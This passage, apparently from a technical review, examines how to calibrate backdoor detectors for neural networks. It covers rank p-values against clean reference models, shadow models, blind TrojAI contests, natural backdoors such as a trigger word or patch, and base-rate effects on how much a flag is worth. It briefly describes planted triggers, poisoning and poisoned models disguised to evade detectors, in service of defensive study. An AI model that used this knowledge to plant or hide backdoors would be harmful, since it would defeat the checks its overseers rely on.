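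*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) gives the exact distribution of the false-positive rate when the models are independent and no scores are tied. Across reference sets, the rate follows a beta distribution with parameters l and n + 1 − l, where l is (n + 1)α rounded down. The mean rate is l/(n + 1).

The calculation is easiest when the tester flags only suspects that score above every reference model, so that l = 1. The true false-alarm rate then exceeds r only if all n reference models score below the level that a share r of all clean models exceed. The probability of this is (1 − r)ⁿ. The same formula applies to a test that raises no false alarms on n clean models, although here those models also set the threshold. For 95% confidence that the rate is at most 5%, the tester needs 59 reference models. A limit of 1% requires 299, and 0.1% requires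 2,995.

| Reference models | Smallest p-value, and average false-positive rate | 95% upper bound on the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% | 25.9% |
| 19 | 5.0% | 14.6% |
| 59 | 1.7% | 5.0% |
| 99 | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| 299 | 0.33% | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.033% | 0.1% |

Nineteen models are enough for a p-value of 0.05, but the rate with one particular set of 19 could be nearly 15%.

With 99 reference models and an alpha of 0.05, the tester flags any suspect that scores above the fifth-highest reference model. The false-alarm rate averages 5% across reference sets, but for one set in 20 it is above 9%. Bates and colleagues show that the relative spread of this rate shrinks only with the square root of nα, where n is the number of reference models, so small alphas need very large sets. Even with 1,600 reference models, a test at the 1% level could have an actual false-alarm rate above 1.5%.

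They also offer adjusted p-values that are valid for at least 90% of reference sets, at every significance level at once. With 1,000 references, the adjustment raises the smallest possible p-value from 0.001 to about 0.0046. This reduces power, but a tester who will use one set for years may prefer the adjusted values.

Suspects ranked against the same reference set have correlated p-values. The correlation between any two is tiny, but the effect adds up over a large batch. Fisher's method, a standard way to combine p-values, could test whether a batch contains any backdoored model. Bates and colleagues calculate that with three times as many suspects as references, and large numbers of both, Fisher's method has a false-positive rate of 20.5% instead of the intended 5%.

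### The running example with 99 reference models

Suppose the tester trains 99 clean ten-class models with the suspect's architecture and training recipe, runs the same 1,000 noise images through each, and records each model's largest count. In this example, 80 of the models have a largest count of 130 or more, and the highest is 240.

Case A, with a largest count of 130, has a p-value of 81/100 = 0.81, compared with 0.013 under the uniform null. Case B's largest count, 300, is higher than that of any reference model, so its p-value is 1/100 = 0.01. A model that put all 1,000 images in one class would also get 0.01, because that is the smallest p-value possible with 99 reference models.

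If the clean models vary more, as in the two-level model with ρ = 0.05, about 12 of the 99 would have a class with 300 or more hits, which gives case B a p-value of 0.13. The beta-binomial calculation with a Bonferroni correction gave the same answer, but unlike ranking, it required a value for ρ and a shape for the distribution. If the clean models were like the networks that Menn and colleagues tested, case B's p-value would be close to 1.

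Running 100,000 noise images per model instead of 1,000 would hardly change the ranks, so case B's p-value would stay about the same.

### CBD: reference models trained on a small dataset

A tester may have some clean images but no accurate clean models. Xiang, Xiong and Li (2023), in *CBD*, designed their "certified backdoor detector" for this situation:

1. The tester trains "shadow models" on the clean images, using the suspect's architecture. Xiang and colleagues usually trained 100 of them, with 5,000 images set aside for the purpose.
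2. For each model, the tester takes one image per class that the model classifies correctly, makes 1,024 noisy copies of each image, and counts the labels.
3. The score is the largest class share over all the copies, which they call the "local dominant probability".
4. The tester ranks the suspect's score among those of the shadow models and flags it if the p-value is at most 0.05.

This statistic is the largest class-selection frequency over a query set of noisy photographs. If the noise is too weak to change any labels, every class gets exactly 1/K of the predictions. Stronger noise should push some copies of ordinary images into the region that a backdoor has enlarged, which raises the target class's share.

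Clean models can also have high scores. In 20 clean models that read house numbers, the largest of the ten shares averaged 44.5%, with a standard deviation of 12.5 percentage points. With 10,240 noisy copies per model, random noise alone would produce a standard deviation of only about half a point. Nearly all the spread is overdispersion, although some of it may come from the photographs chosen for each model. Case B's 30% would be below average among these models.

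The p-value formula in *CBD* leaves out the 1 in the numerator, so a suspect that scores above every shadow model gets a p-value of zero. With 100 shadow models, this raises the average false-positive rate at the 0.05 level from 5.0% to 5.9%. The paper's bound on the false-positive rate accounts for this.

The tester can also treat the highest 10% or 20% of the shadow models' scores as outliers and drop them, an optional step that matters much more. It is meant for shadow models trained on few images, which sometimes have extremely high scores that push up the threshold. If those scores are a normal part of the clean distribution, dropping 20% raises the average false-positive rate from 5.9% to 24.8%.

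Shadow models are trained on less data than the suspect's developer used, so they are not exchangeable with a clean suspect. Xiang and colleagues assume that shadow models' scores stochastically dominate those of clean suspects, meaning that the fraction of shadow models above any threshold is at least the fraction of clean suspects above it. Under this assumption, the mismatch makes the test miss more backdoors but does not add false alarms. They argue that poor training moves a model's class boundaries and so increases its largest share, and the shadow models scored higher than the clean ones on all four of their datasets.

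This table gives the share of backdoored models flagged, averaged over three types of trigger with 20 models each, followed by the share of clean models flagged:

| Method | Average false-positive rate if shadow and clean models score alike | Traffic signs | House numbers | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBD, no scores dropped | 5.9% | 83% / 0% | 85% / 0% | 65% / 0% |
| CBD, highest 10% dropped | 14.9% | 92% / 0% | 90% / 0% | 77% / 20% |
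| CBD, highest 20% dropped | 24.8% | 93% / 0% | 95% / 0% | 78% / 25% |
| Neural Cleanse | – | 48% / 20% | 92% / 40% | 63% / 20% |

The percentages of clean models flagged are all multiples of five, so each dataset probably had 20 clean models. With so few models, a result of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to 14%. On traffic signs and house numbers, the shadow models scored higher than the clean ones, which seems to have left a wide margin against false alarms. On CIFAR-10 there was little or no margin. After dropping the highest 20% of shadow scores, the test flagged 25% of clean models, almost exactly the rate expected if shadow and clean models scored alike.

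Another experiment supports the assumption. Xiang and colleagues trained new shadow models on only 100 images per class and again dropped the highest 20% of scores. On CIFAR-10, false alarms fell from 25% to zero and detection fell from 78% to 58%, because worse training had raised the shadow models' scores, which raised the threshold.

**The certificate.** CBD also comes with a condition under which it is certain to detect a backdoor. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise and S the score that a suspect must exceed to be flagged. For each test image with the trigger added, find the share of noisy copies that the model still assigns to the target, and let π be the lowest of these shares. Detection is guaranteed if the trigger's size, measured as the Euclidean length of its pixel changes, is below

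σ × [Φ⁻¹(1 − S) − Φ⁻¹(1 − π)].

With σ = 1.14 (the value used for CIFAR-10), a threshold of 0.5 and a π of 0.95, the method is certain to find any trigger smaller than about 1.9, because noisy copies of an ordinary image overlap heavily with noisy copies of the same image with the trigger. Only someone who knows the trigger can check whether a given attack meets this condition. In tests with faint random triggers, up to 98% of the attacks on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs met it. When the trigger was a small but conspicuous patch on traffic signs, only 5% of the attacks met it, although the method detected 75% of these patch attacks.

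### Mystery shopping

Reference models match the suspect best when the tester decides how the suspect is trained. In *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, Berta, Danner and colleagues (2025) imagine a consumer-protection authority that poses as a customer. It sends a company a dataset and a complete training recipe, then checks the returned model for a backdoor. The authority also trains its own reference models with the same data and recipe, varying only the random seed, because even an honest company could not reproduce a training run exactly.

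In this study, the attacker creates a backdoor by adding unrelated images to one class in the training data. A model trained to recognise animals and vehicles might then label fruit "horse". These backdoors have no trigger pattern, and detectors that search for a small trigger mostly failed on the models.

The authority's pool contains 14 clean and 14 poisoned models. To compare two models, the authority runs the same images through both and measures the angle between their lists of class scores for each image. The distance between the models is the standard deviation of these angles across the images. A suspect's score is its median distance from the clean models in the pool.

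With 14 clean models, a rank p-value cannot go below 1/15, or 6.7%. Berta and colleagues instead choose the threshold that best separates the clean models from the poisoned ones, by maximising Youden's J. J is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, so it is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. This method needs fewer clean models than a rank test, but it does not fix the false-positive rate in advance, and the threshold depends on which backdoors the authority chose to plant.

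To evaluate the method, they classified each of the 28 models with a threshold based on the others. For ordinary training on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, J was 0.86 with test images as queries, meaning they classified 26 of the 28 correctly. With adversarial training, which makes a network resistant to small malicious changes in its input, J reached 1.00 on both datasets in the best settings. They recommend adversarial training, since the authority can choose the recipe.

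A perfect score on 14 clean models is still consistent with a false-positive rate of up to 19%. The score is also somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the combination of image set, distance and summary statistic after comparing 100 of them on these same pools. The best kind of query image changed with the task. Images that the method generates from the suspect model worked best against attackers who tried to evade detection, but on a face-recognition dataset they gave a J of 0.07, compared with 0.71 for training images.

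Those attackers trained the poisoned model to imitate a clean one on ordinary images. On 25 clean and 25 poisoned models, some disguised in this way, J averaged 0.68 with reference pools of 28 models and was 0.72 with a pool of 180. More reference models helped only slightly because they make the threshold more accurate but do not move the disguised models away from the clean ones.

Berta and colleagues estimate the cost at about 100 times that of training one model, but the authority can reuse the pool for as long as the task stays secret. They also warn that a company could cause a false alarm if it saves money by training for fewer epochs (passes through the data) than agreed. This isn't a backdoor, though an authority might want to know about it too.

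### When exchangeability fails

The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, can have the same effect. In a test of only six clean models, *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* reported two false alarms, both on models trained at a quarter of the usual rate. They scored just 5% and 6% above the threshold.

The statistic starts from the change that fine-tuning made to the suspect's weights and subtracts the change in a clean reference model. A low learning rate makes the suspect's change smaller, so the difference is probably unlike any difference between two clean models trained in the usual way. The remedy was to rescale every model's change to the typical size among clean models before subtracting. With this rescaling, the test flagged none of the six clean models and still detected every backdoored model in the run.

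Rescaling removes one known difference between recipes but leaves the others. With no false alarms among six models, the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as 39%. For one of the three types of language model in the study, the threshold came from a single clean model.

Araz and Spannowsky show how quickly errors grow when exchangeability fails. In a simulation, they made the harmless test scores 25% larger than the reference scores, which raised the false-positive rate of a test at the 5% level to about 10%. On a public physics dataset, a mismatch between the reference and test regions produced an apparent discovery of about 46 standard deviations from background events alone. More data only made this false result look more certain. Similarly, 3,000 reference models trained with the wrong recipe would give a very precise estimate of the wrong threshold.

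A pooled reference set can hide this kind of failure. In another of their simulations, the data came from six groups with different typical scores. The false-positive rate was correct overall, but the groups' average p-values, which should all have been 0.5, ranged from 0.33 to 0.66. A tester who mixes several architectures in one reference set could likewise flag too few models of one architecture and too many of another.

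### A false-alarm limit set in advance

The most carefully reported false-positive rate comes from *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026), which does not count classes. The study tested whether a large language model can spot a backdoor in a fine-tuned version of a small code-writing model. A script lists the words that the fine-tuning affected most and notes how many clean reference models show the same effect. The large model reads this output, along with a description of what the fine-tuning was supposed to do, and decides whether to flag the fine-tuned model.

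Before building the test set, Bulut fixed the script, the prompt, the threshold and the criteria for success. One criterion allowed the method to flag at most nine of 320 clean models, the largest number that keeps the 95% upper bound on the false-alarm rate below 5%. It flagged seven, a rate of 2.2% with an upper bound of 4.07%. It also flagged 40 of the 47 models with the main type of backdoor.

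Zero false alarms on 59 clean models would have supported the same claim. But a test with a true false-alarm rate of 2% would fail that requirement about 70% of the time, by raising at least one false alarm. With 320 models and a limit of nine false alarms, the same test would pass about 89% of the time.

Each of the 320 models had its own random seed and training data. Bulut also built sets of models that shared seeds, which are useful for comparing backdoored models with clean ones, but left them out of the false-positive rate because they are not independent. The reviewer reread the seven wrongly flagged pages with a description that allowed one particular change, and flagged five of them again. Most of the errors therefore came from the models and not from chance in a single review, so repeating the review would not remove them.

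Testing a threshold only on the models used to set it can make its false alarm rate look too low. Bulut set the threshold for a simple scripted rule, which used the same pages, at the lowest value that flagged no clean model in the development set. The rule then flagged 26 of the 320 new models (8.1%).

All 320 clean models started from the same base model, and the clean reference models used the same training settings. Bulut did not test references made with a different recipe, so the 4.07% bound applies only when the tester can match the supplier's recipe.

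### Matching the suspect

The reference models have to match the suspect in architecture, class balance and training recipe, and be tested on the same query set. The recipe includes the loss function, optimiser, learning rate, number of epochs and data augmentation, but each model should get a new random seed. If the supplier fine-tuned the suspect from a public base model, the references should start from that base too. They also need about as many training images as the suspect had, from a similar source if the original data are unavailable.

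Suppliers often leave out some of these details. If the learning rate is unknown, the tester can draw one at random for each reference model from the range developers normally use. The scores will spread out more and the test will lose power, but an unusual learning rate is less likely to cause a false alarm. Alternatively, the tester can train a separate group for each plausible recipe, rank the suspect within each group, and keep the highest p-value. This is valid if one of the recipes is right. The smallest possible p-value then depends on the size of each group. For example, 99 models split evenly between three recipes give a minimum of 1/34, or 0.029.

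Screeners can check the match with a few clean models that somebody else trained. If these models are exchangeable with the references, their p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. If most are below 0.2, the references are a poor match, and a low p-value for the suspect is weak evidence of a backdoor.

Some downloaded reference models may also have backdoors. If these models score high, they make the test stricter. When Araz and Spannowsky replaced 5% of the references in a simulation with genuine anomalies, the false-positive rate at the 5% level fell to about 0.9%, and the test lost power. Dropping the highest scores would restore that power if they come from backdoored models, but would cause the same false alarms as in CBD if the models are clean.

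### When there are only a few clean models

Training more references may take less time than it sounds for small networks. Xiang and colleagues needed 31 to 45 seconds per shadow model on one graphics card for their three smaller datasets, so 299 models would take under four hours. For a dataset with 200 classes, each model took 41 minutes, so 299 would take more than eight days. For a large language model, even ten full training runs may be impractical.

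Suppose the tester has ten clean models. Their largest class shares average 18%, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, and none is above 30%, the suspect's share. The rank p-value is 1/11 = 0.09. If the tester assumes that clean shares follow a normal distribution, the suspect's distance from the mean is

t = (0.30 − 0.18) / (0.04 × √(1 + 1/10)) = 2.86.

With nine degrees of freedom, this gives a p-value of about 0.009. The tenfold reduction comes entirely from assuming a normal distribution, which ten models are too few to confirm. Class shares often have a long upper tail, in which case the true p-value would be higher. The tester should report both p-values and say that the second assumes a normal distribution.

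Checkpoints from one training run do not count as extra reference models. The tester can use shadow models trained on a small dataset if willing to assume that they score at least as high as fully trained clean models. The tester can check this assumption with a few fully trained clean models. If these score higher than most of the shadow models, the assumption is probably false and the threshold is too low.

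## Blind contests and downloaded models: which clean models raise false alarms

Developers usually test a detector on models they trained themselves, which may be more alike than the models a tester will meet later. In a blind contest, somebody else trains the models and keeps secret which ones have backdoors. TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme, ran a series of these contests from 2020. Its final report, by Reese and colleagues, includes a study of clean models that several teams wrongly flagged as backdoored.

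### How TrojAI tested detectors

The organisers trained 19,264 models, roughly half of them with backdoors. They ran the contest in rounds, each with its own task, such as recognising traffic signs or judging whether a review was positive. In most rounds they split the models into three sets:

- **Training models**, which the organisers published so that teams could build their detectors.
- **Test models**, which stayed hidden on NIST's computers. Teams sent in their software about every 12 hours at most, and NIST ran it without an internet connection and published the scores.
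- **Holdout models**, also hidden, which the organisers used to check whether teams had tuned their detectors to the test models through repeated submissions.

The training sets shrank over the years because the organisers wanted detectors that could work with little data. Teams got 1,000 training models in June 2020, 12 in an April 2024 round on language models, and just one clean and one backdoored model in some rounds. A rank p-value can be as low as 0.002 with 500 clean models but no lower than 0.5 with one, so teams with only one clean model had to set their thresholds some other way.

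At first the main score was cross-entropy. For each model, a team gave the probability that it had a backdoor, and the penalty was −ln(the probability given to the right answer), averaged over all models. The penalty for giving a clean model a 90% probability of a backdoor is 2.3, and for 100% it is infinite. Teams soon learned to avoid extreme answers. In August 2020, one team's detector ranked backdoored models above clean ones 71% of the time, yet its cross-entropy was 6.19, compared with 0.69 for answering 50% for every model.

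The organisers eventually made ROC-AUC the main score because teams were spending so much time adjusting their probabilities. ROC-AUC depends only on how a detector ranks the models.

### What ROC-AUC leaves out

The ROC curve plots power against the false-positive rate for every threshold on a detector's score. ROC-AUC (or AUC) is the area under this curve. As with DistScan, it is the chance that a random backdoored model outscores a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

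Suppose two detectors each score 100 clean and 100 backdoored models:

- Detector A ranks 90 backdoored models above all the clean ones, and the other ten below all the clean ones.
- Detector B ranks ten clean models above all the backdoored ones, and the other 90 below all the backdoored ones.

Each detector puts 9,000 of the 10,000 possible pairs in the right order, so both have an AUC of 0.90. But their ROC curves are very different:

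| False-positive rate allowed | Power of detector A | Power of detector B |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 0% |
| 5% | 90% | 0% |
| 10% | 90% | 100% |
| 20% | 90% | 100% |

Detector B catches no backdoored models at false-positive rates below 10%, because a tenth of clean models look more suspicious than any backdoored one. Real ROC curves usually lie between these extremes. In TrojAI's first round, a team from Purdue University achieved an AUC of 0.91. If clean and backdoored scores followed normal distributions with the same spread, that AUC would correspond to a power of about 60% at a false-positive rate of 5%, 33% at 1% and 12% at 0.1%.

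An AUC also doesn't show where to put the threshold. If every model in a new batch, clean or backdoored, scored five points higher, the AUC would be the same, but the old threshold might flag nearly all of them.

Security researchers therefore often look at the part of the curve where the false-positive rate is low. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends using the curve only up to a tolerable false-positive rate. *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2026), which looks for sabotaged parts of computer chips, reports that its best detector found 55.6% of them at a false-positive rate of at most 0.1%, and 69.4% at 0.5%. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) gives the AUC and the power at a 5% false-positive rate.

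Low false-alarm rates are also the hardest to measure. TrojAI's first round had only 50 clean test models, so one false alarm meant a rate of 2%, and a detector with none could still have had a true rate as high as 5.8% (the one-sided 95% upper bound). The AUC uses all 2,500 pairs of clean and backdoored models, which makes it better for ranking teams when there are few models.

A detector with a perfect AUC on a small test set may still raise many false alarms or do poorly on less reliable backdoors. Four teams reached an AUC of 1.00 in the April 2024 round, which had 12 test models. If six of these were clean, a threshold that flagged none of them could still have a false-positive rate of up to 39%. When the organisers tried the same four detectors on models whose backdoors worked less reliably, the weakest detector did about as well as guessing.

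### Overfitting, but to the training models

A team that submits often enough could learn the test set by trial and error. To check for this, Reese and colleagues ran the submissions from the February 2021 round on the training, test and holdout models. Detectors tuned to the test models should have done better on them than on the holdout models, but there was no significant difference.

One team's second, third and fourth submissions overfitted to the training models, doing very well on them and poorly on both hidden sets. Its fifth did worse on the training models but better on the hidden sets. A false-positive rate measured on the training models would probably have been too low, as it was for Bulut's scripted rule.

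The test and holdout models in a round came from the same process, so similar scores on both don't show that a detector works on models made differently. The organisers also ran detectors from each of three image-classification rounds on the models from the other two. One team's detectors did well on the round they were built for but poorly on the others, while another team's later submissions worked reasonably well on all three. In a wider analysis, many detectors still worked when the architecture or dataset changed but were extremely sensitive to learning rates and the number of training epochs. A threshold set on models from one training recipe may therefore fail on models from another, because the two sets of models are not exchangeable.

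### Clean models that fooled half the teams

For each of the first 12 rounds, the organisers took every team's best submission and counted how many teams classified each clean test model correctly. They treated a model as flagged if the detector's confidence in a backdoor was above 0.5. A clean model that at least half the teams flagged became a "natural vulnerability candidate".

Across all 12 rounds, 126 of 1,730 clean models (7.3%) were candidates. The share was between 4% and 14% in nine rounds and between 1% and 3% in the other three. Round 1 had seven candidates among 50 clean models, and round 5 had 36 among 252.

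These counts alone don't prove that the teams made the same mistakes for the same reasons. If four teams each flagged 10% of clean models independently, two or more would flag a given clean model 5.2% of the time. With six teams, three or more would flag it 1.6% of the time.

Round 2 had only two candidates among 72 clean models, but *DECK* (Tao, Liu and colleagues, 2022) reports that many teams in rounds like it had large numbers of false positives. Either the teams were wrong about different models, or their best submissions had fixed most of the errors.

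### What the candidates had in common

Better evidence for shared errors comes from how the candidates were trained. The organisers tested one training setting at a time, under the null hypothesis that the candidates were a random selection of models as far as that setting was concerned:

1. They drew 10,000 random groups of models, each the same size as the group of candidates.
2. They measured how far the candidates' values for the setting differed from those of each random group. For numbers, the distance was the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. For categories, it was the largest difference in any category's share.
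3. They averaged these distances, then calculated the same average for each random group compared with all the others.
4. They called the setting significant if the candidates' average distance was larger than that of 95% of the random groups.

This test assumes nothing about the shape of the distributions, but it doesn't correct for the number of settings tested. TrojAI rounds had about 50 settings on average. If the organisers tested 50 and none mattered, two or three would still appear to matter by chance.

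In round 4, only the strength of adversarial training (the size of the malicious changes that the model learned to resist) passed. This is weak evidence, given six candidates and so many settings. But the same link appeared in round 5, and the organisers list it first among the general trends. They also warn that no trend held in every round, and that many clean models with the same settings fooled few detectors.

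The organisers had used adversarial training partly to make planted backdoors easier to distinguish from ordinary weaknesses. Berta and colleagues also found that it helped separate clean from poisoned models. The results may differ because Berta's reference models all had the same training as the suspect, while TrojAI mixed models with different strengths of adversarial training. A detector built on such a mixture might treat the models with the strongest adversarial training as abnormal.

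The training data mattered too. In round 5, half of the 36 candidates were trained on one of the 11 datasets, Amazon reviews of groceries and gourmet food. If the candidates had been spread evenly across the datasets, only about three would have been trained on it. Rounds 6 and 9 showed a similar pattern. The grocery reviews may produce models with real weaknesses, or the detectors may have trouble with models trained on unusual text. Either way, a tester could avoid many of these false alarms by comparing such a model with clean models trained on similar reviews.

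### Searching clean models for triggers

The organisers searched clean and backdoored traffic-sign models from round 11 to find out whether clean models contain something like a trigger. They optimised small image patches to make each model misclassify signs, varying the patch size and placing the patch either on the sign or in the background. They ran each search five times from different random starts.

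The patches worked about equally well on clean and backdoored models. The main exception was a group of backdoored models on which small patches worked unusually well, often because the search had found the planted trigger. Once the organisers removed these cases, the two distributions looked alike. Plain black or random-noise patches were much less effective, so the result depended on optimising the pattern.

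Reese and colleagues conclude that the natural weaknesses did not seem to distort the contest's scores and were less severe than the planted triggers, which nearly always worked. Yet the final chapter of their report says that natural weaknesses often led to false positives. The patch experiment can't settle this, because round 11 had only one candidate among its 108 clean models. The organisers would need to run the same search on an image-classification round with more candidates, such as round 3, which had 11, and check whether the candidates are easier to attack than other clean models.

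### When detectors agree

It is tempting to treat a flag from a second detector as confirmation of the first. Suppose each of two detectors flags 10% of clean models. If their errors were independent, both would flag the same clean model 1% of the time. With a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, the rate would be

0.1 × 0.1 + 0.5 × (0.1 × 0.9) = 5.5%.

Adding a third or fourth detector may not help much either. If every available detector wrongly flags the same 5% of clean models, requiring a flag from all of them cannot bring the false-positive rate below 5%.

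Combining detectors can still be worthwhile. In round 3, the organisers trained a classifier on the outputs of 17 detectors from three teams. Its cross-entropy was 0.148, while classifiers that used only one team's detectors had cross-entropies 0.08 to 0.23 higher. The teams' errors therefore differed, and the combined classifier could learn from labelled models which detectors to rely on.

Measuring the false-positive rate of a combined test requires running the whole test on clean models. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) flags a model only if two groups of suspicious classes overlap, yet it still flagged 12 of 48 clean models (25%, with a 95% interval of about 14% to 40%). False alarms were less common with more classes, which makes sense because the two groups are less likely to overlap by chance. For example, if each group contained one class chosen at random, they would overlap 10% of the time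 with ten classes but only 1% of the time with 100.

### Backdoors that nobody planted

In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) searched 56 models downloaded from the internet, which they assumed had not been tampered with. The models were 40 image classifiers, 14 language models and two models that analyse computer code. They found 315 "natural backdoors", with at least one in every model.

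A natural backdoor is a fixed change to the input that makes a normally trained model give the wrong answer, though a person would still classify the input correctly. The researchers counted a change only if it was no larger than the one in a comparable planted backdoor. A patch covering 0.9% of the picture made a standard VGG16 network assign 93.8% of 50,000 test images to one class. A planted trigger used for comparison covered 4.6%. Adding the word "tomatoes" changed one language model's label for 90% of test film reviews.

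Some of the 315 are less worrying than these. One type, which replaces half of the picture with part of an image from another class, worked more than 99% of the time on average, but a person might also hesitate over such a picture.

Three existing scanners, including *Neural Cleanse*, found between 24 and 65 of the natural backdoors. These numbers count working triggers and are not false-positive rates. *Neural Cleanse* compares a model's classes with each other, so it might not flag a model in which every class has a small natural trigger.

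These natural weaknesses seem to come mainly from the training data. Most triggers built to work on three CIFAR-10 networks also worked more than 70% of the time on five others with different architectures. Reference models trained on the same data as a suspect should therefore share many of its natural weaknesses, and a rank test would treat those weaknesses as normal.

Adversarial training reduced the problem somewhat. The search found no patch within the size limit for the network with the strongest adversarial training of the five, but that network's accuracy was only 56%, compared with 76% for an ordinary one. This makes it less likely that TrojAI's strongly adversarially trained models raised false alarms because they had more natural backdoors, and the alarms may instead have been detector errors.

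A search can also find working triggers in a backdoored model without finding the planted one. In a contest described in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024), the winning team's triggers forced the target output 98.7% of the time, but the team's score for recovering the planted triggers was 0.167 out of 1.

### Whether such a flag is a false positive

Researchers disagree about what to call these findings. *EX-RAY* (Liu, 2021) treats them as false alarms. Its method compares a suspected trigger with the features that normally distinguish the two classes, and dismisses the trigger if they match. On models from TrojAI rounds 2 to 4 and some ImageNet models, this removed 78% to 100% of an existing scanner's false positives, but increased missed backdoors by up to 30%. Reese and colleagues prefer "natural vulnerability" to "natural trojan" because "trojan" implies intent.

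Others count these false alarms as real backdoors. *TABOR* (2019) described a scanner's false alarms as naturally existing backdoors. Tao and colleagues compare natural backdoors to software bugs, which are dangerous whether or not anyone introduced them on purpose, and argue that attackers can exploit natural and planted backdoors equally. In *DECK*, Tao and colleagues deliberately treat the two alike and retrain models to resist both. This retraining removed every false positive that the leading team in TrojAI reported.

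"Equally" seems too strong. An attacker who planted a trigger already knows it and has made sure it works. To find a natural trigger, an attacker needs access to the model, or at least to similar models trained on the same data.

The two sides are mostly answering different questions, which have different null hypotheses:

| | Did somebody tamper with the model? | Does the model have an exploitable weakness? |
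|---|---|---|
| Null hypothesis | Nobody planted a backdoor | No trigger within a set size works on more than, say, 80% of images |
| Source of the null distribution | Clean models trained in the same way | The binomial distribution, applied to fresh images |
| What makes the test more reliable | More clean models | More images |
| A flag on the downloaded VGG16 network | False positive | Correct |

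If a test is meant to detect tampering, its null distribution should include clean models with natural weaknesses. Flagging a clean model because it has a natural backdoor is a false alarm, even if the trigger works perfectly.

If the question is whether the model has a weakness, the tester can check the suspect directly. Suppose a search produces a small patch, and the tester puts it on 500 images that the search did not use. If the patch works on 450 of them, the p-value against a true success rate of 80% is about one in a billion. Because the claim is only about this model, the tester needs no reference models, and more queries do help here.

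Reference models could be misleading for this second question. Every model that Tao and colleagues downloaded had at least one natural backdoor, so a suspect model can look normal and still be easy to attack. A failed search doesn't show that a model is safe either, since a better search might succeed. *Neural Cleanse* found 24 natural backdoors in the downloaded models, while Tao and colleagues' own search found 315 in the same models.

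## What a flag and a pass are worth in a security decision

The probability that a flagged model is backdoored, called the predictive value of a flag, depends on how common backdoors are as well as on the test's false-positive rate. A tester cannot learn how common backdoors are by calibrating on clean models, so the false-positive rate alone is not enough to calculate this probability.

### From false-positive rate to predictive value

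Let π be the prevalence, meaning the share of all screened models that are backdoored. A share π × power of all models are backdoored and get a flag, and a share (1 − π) × FPR are clean and get one, where FPR is the false-positive rate. By Bayes' rule, the predictive value of a flag is

π × power / [π × power + (1 − π) × FPR].

Suppose ten of 10,000 models are backdoored, and the test has a power of 95% and a false-positive rate of 5%. On average it flags 9.5 of the backdoored models and about 500 of the 9,990 clean ones, so only 1.9% of its flags are correct. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, there are about ten false alarms and 49% of the flags are correct. This table gives the predictive value for a test with 95% power:

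| Prevalence | FPR 5% | FPR 1% | FPR 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 16% | 49% | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.9% | 8.7% | 49% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 0.9% | 8.7% |

Most detection experiments and contests resemble the first row, because about half of their models have backdoors. A detector that looks excellent in these tests can be wrong about nearly every model it flags in ordinary use.

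This problem arose in computer security long before backdoor screening. In *The Base-rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) argued that the false-alarm rate limits how useful an intrusion detector can be, because attacks make up so little of the activity it monitors. In Axelsson's opening medical example, a test is 99% accurate and one person in 10,000 has the disease, so a patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

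In the example with a 5% false-positive rate, raising the power from 95% to 100% raises the predictive value only from 1.9% to 2.0%. Yet researchers report power much more often than the false-positive rate. In *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) observe that almost all published defences are evaluated only on backdoored models, with no false-positive rate.

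The number of reference models also limits how reliable a flag can be. With 99 references, a rank test that ever flags anything has an average false-positive rate of at least 1%. If 1 in 1,000 models is backdoored, at most about 9% of the test's flags would be correct, even if it caught every backdoored model.

### How common backdoored models are

There seems to be no reliable estimate of how many public models have trained-in backdoors. Most published counts are of malicious files, which are a different threat. Some model file formats can contain code that runs when a user loads or runs the model. Malicious code of this kind attacks the user's computer and need not affect the model's predictions. A trained-in backdoor consists only of weights, so a scanner that looks for harmful code would miss it. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro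 and colleagues, 2026) covers 77,974 models from Hugging Face, the largest public model hub, but explicitly excludes attacks on a model's predictions.

Malicious files give a real example of the base-rate problem. In *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, Ali and Case (2026) ran 145,000 recently uploaded models from three hubs and recorded what each did to the computer. They found 41 malicious models, all among the 105,000 from Hugging Face. They also tested 10,000 of the models with four existing scanners, which search files for suspicious code without running it. Together the scanners flagged 565 models, and manual inspection confirmed only eight as malicious. The false-positive rate was about 5.6%, and 1.4% of the flags were correct.

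One of those scanners, ModelScan, had done much better on a standard test set in which a quarter of the files were malicious. It caught 75 of the 84 malicious files and wrongly flagged 16 of the 252 harmless ones, so 82% of its flags were correct. With the same error rates on 10,000 models, eight of them malicious, about 1% of its flags would be correct.

Some larger counts include code that may not be an attack. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* (2025) reports 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models on Hugging Face, but the company's scanner treats any code that could run as unsafe, whatever its purpose.

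The nearest thing to a survey of trained-in backdoors is *TokenScanner* (Liu and Zhang, 2026), which tested LoRAs, small add-ons that change what an image generator produces. Its method scores how strongly a LoRA responds to each word in the generator's vocabulary. It flags a LoRA whose score is at or above the 90th percentile of 200 reference LoRAs, so it should flag about 10% of clean ones. It flagged 92 of 840 popular public LoRAs, or 10.95%.

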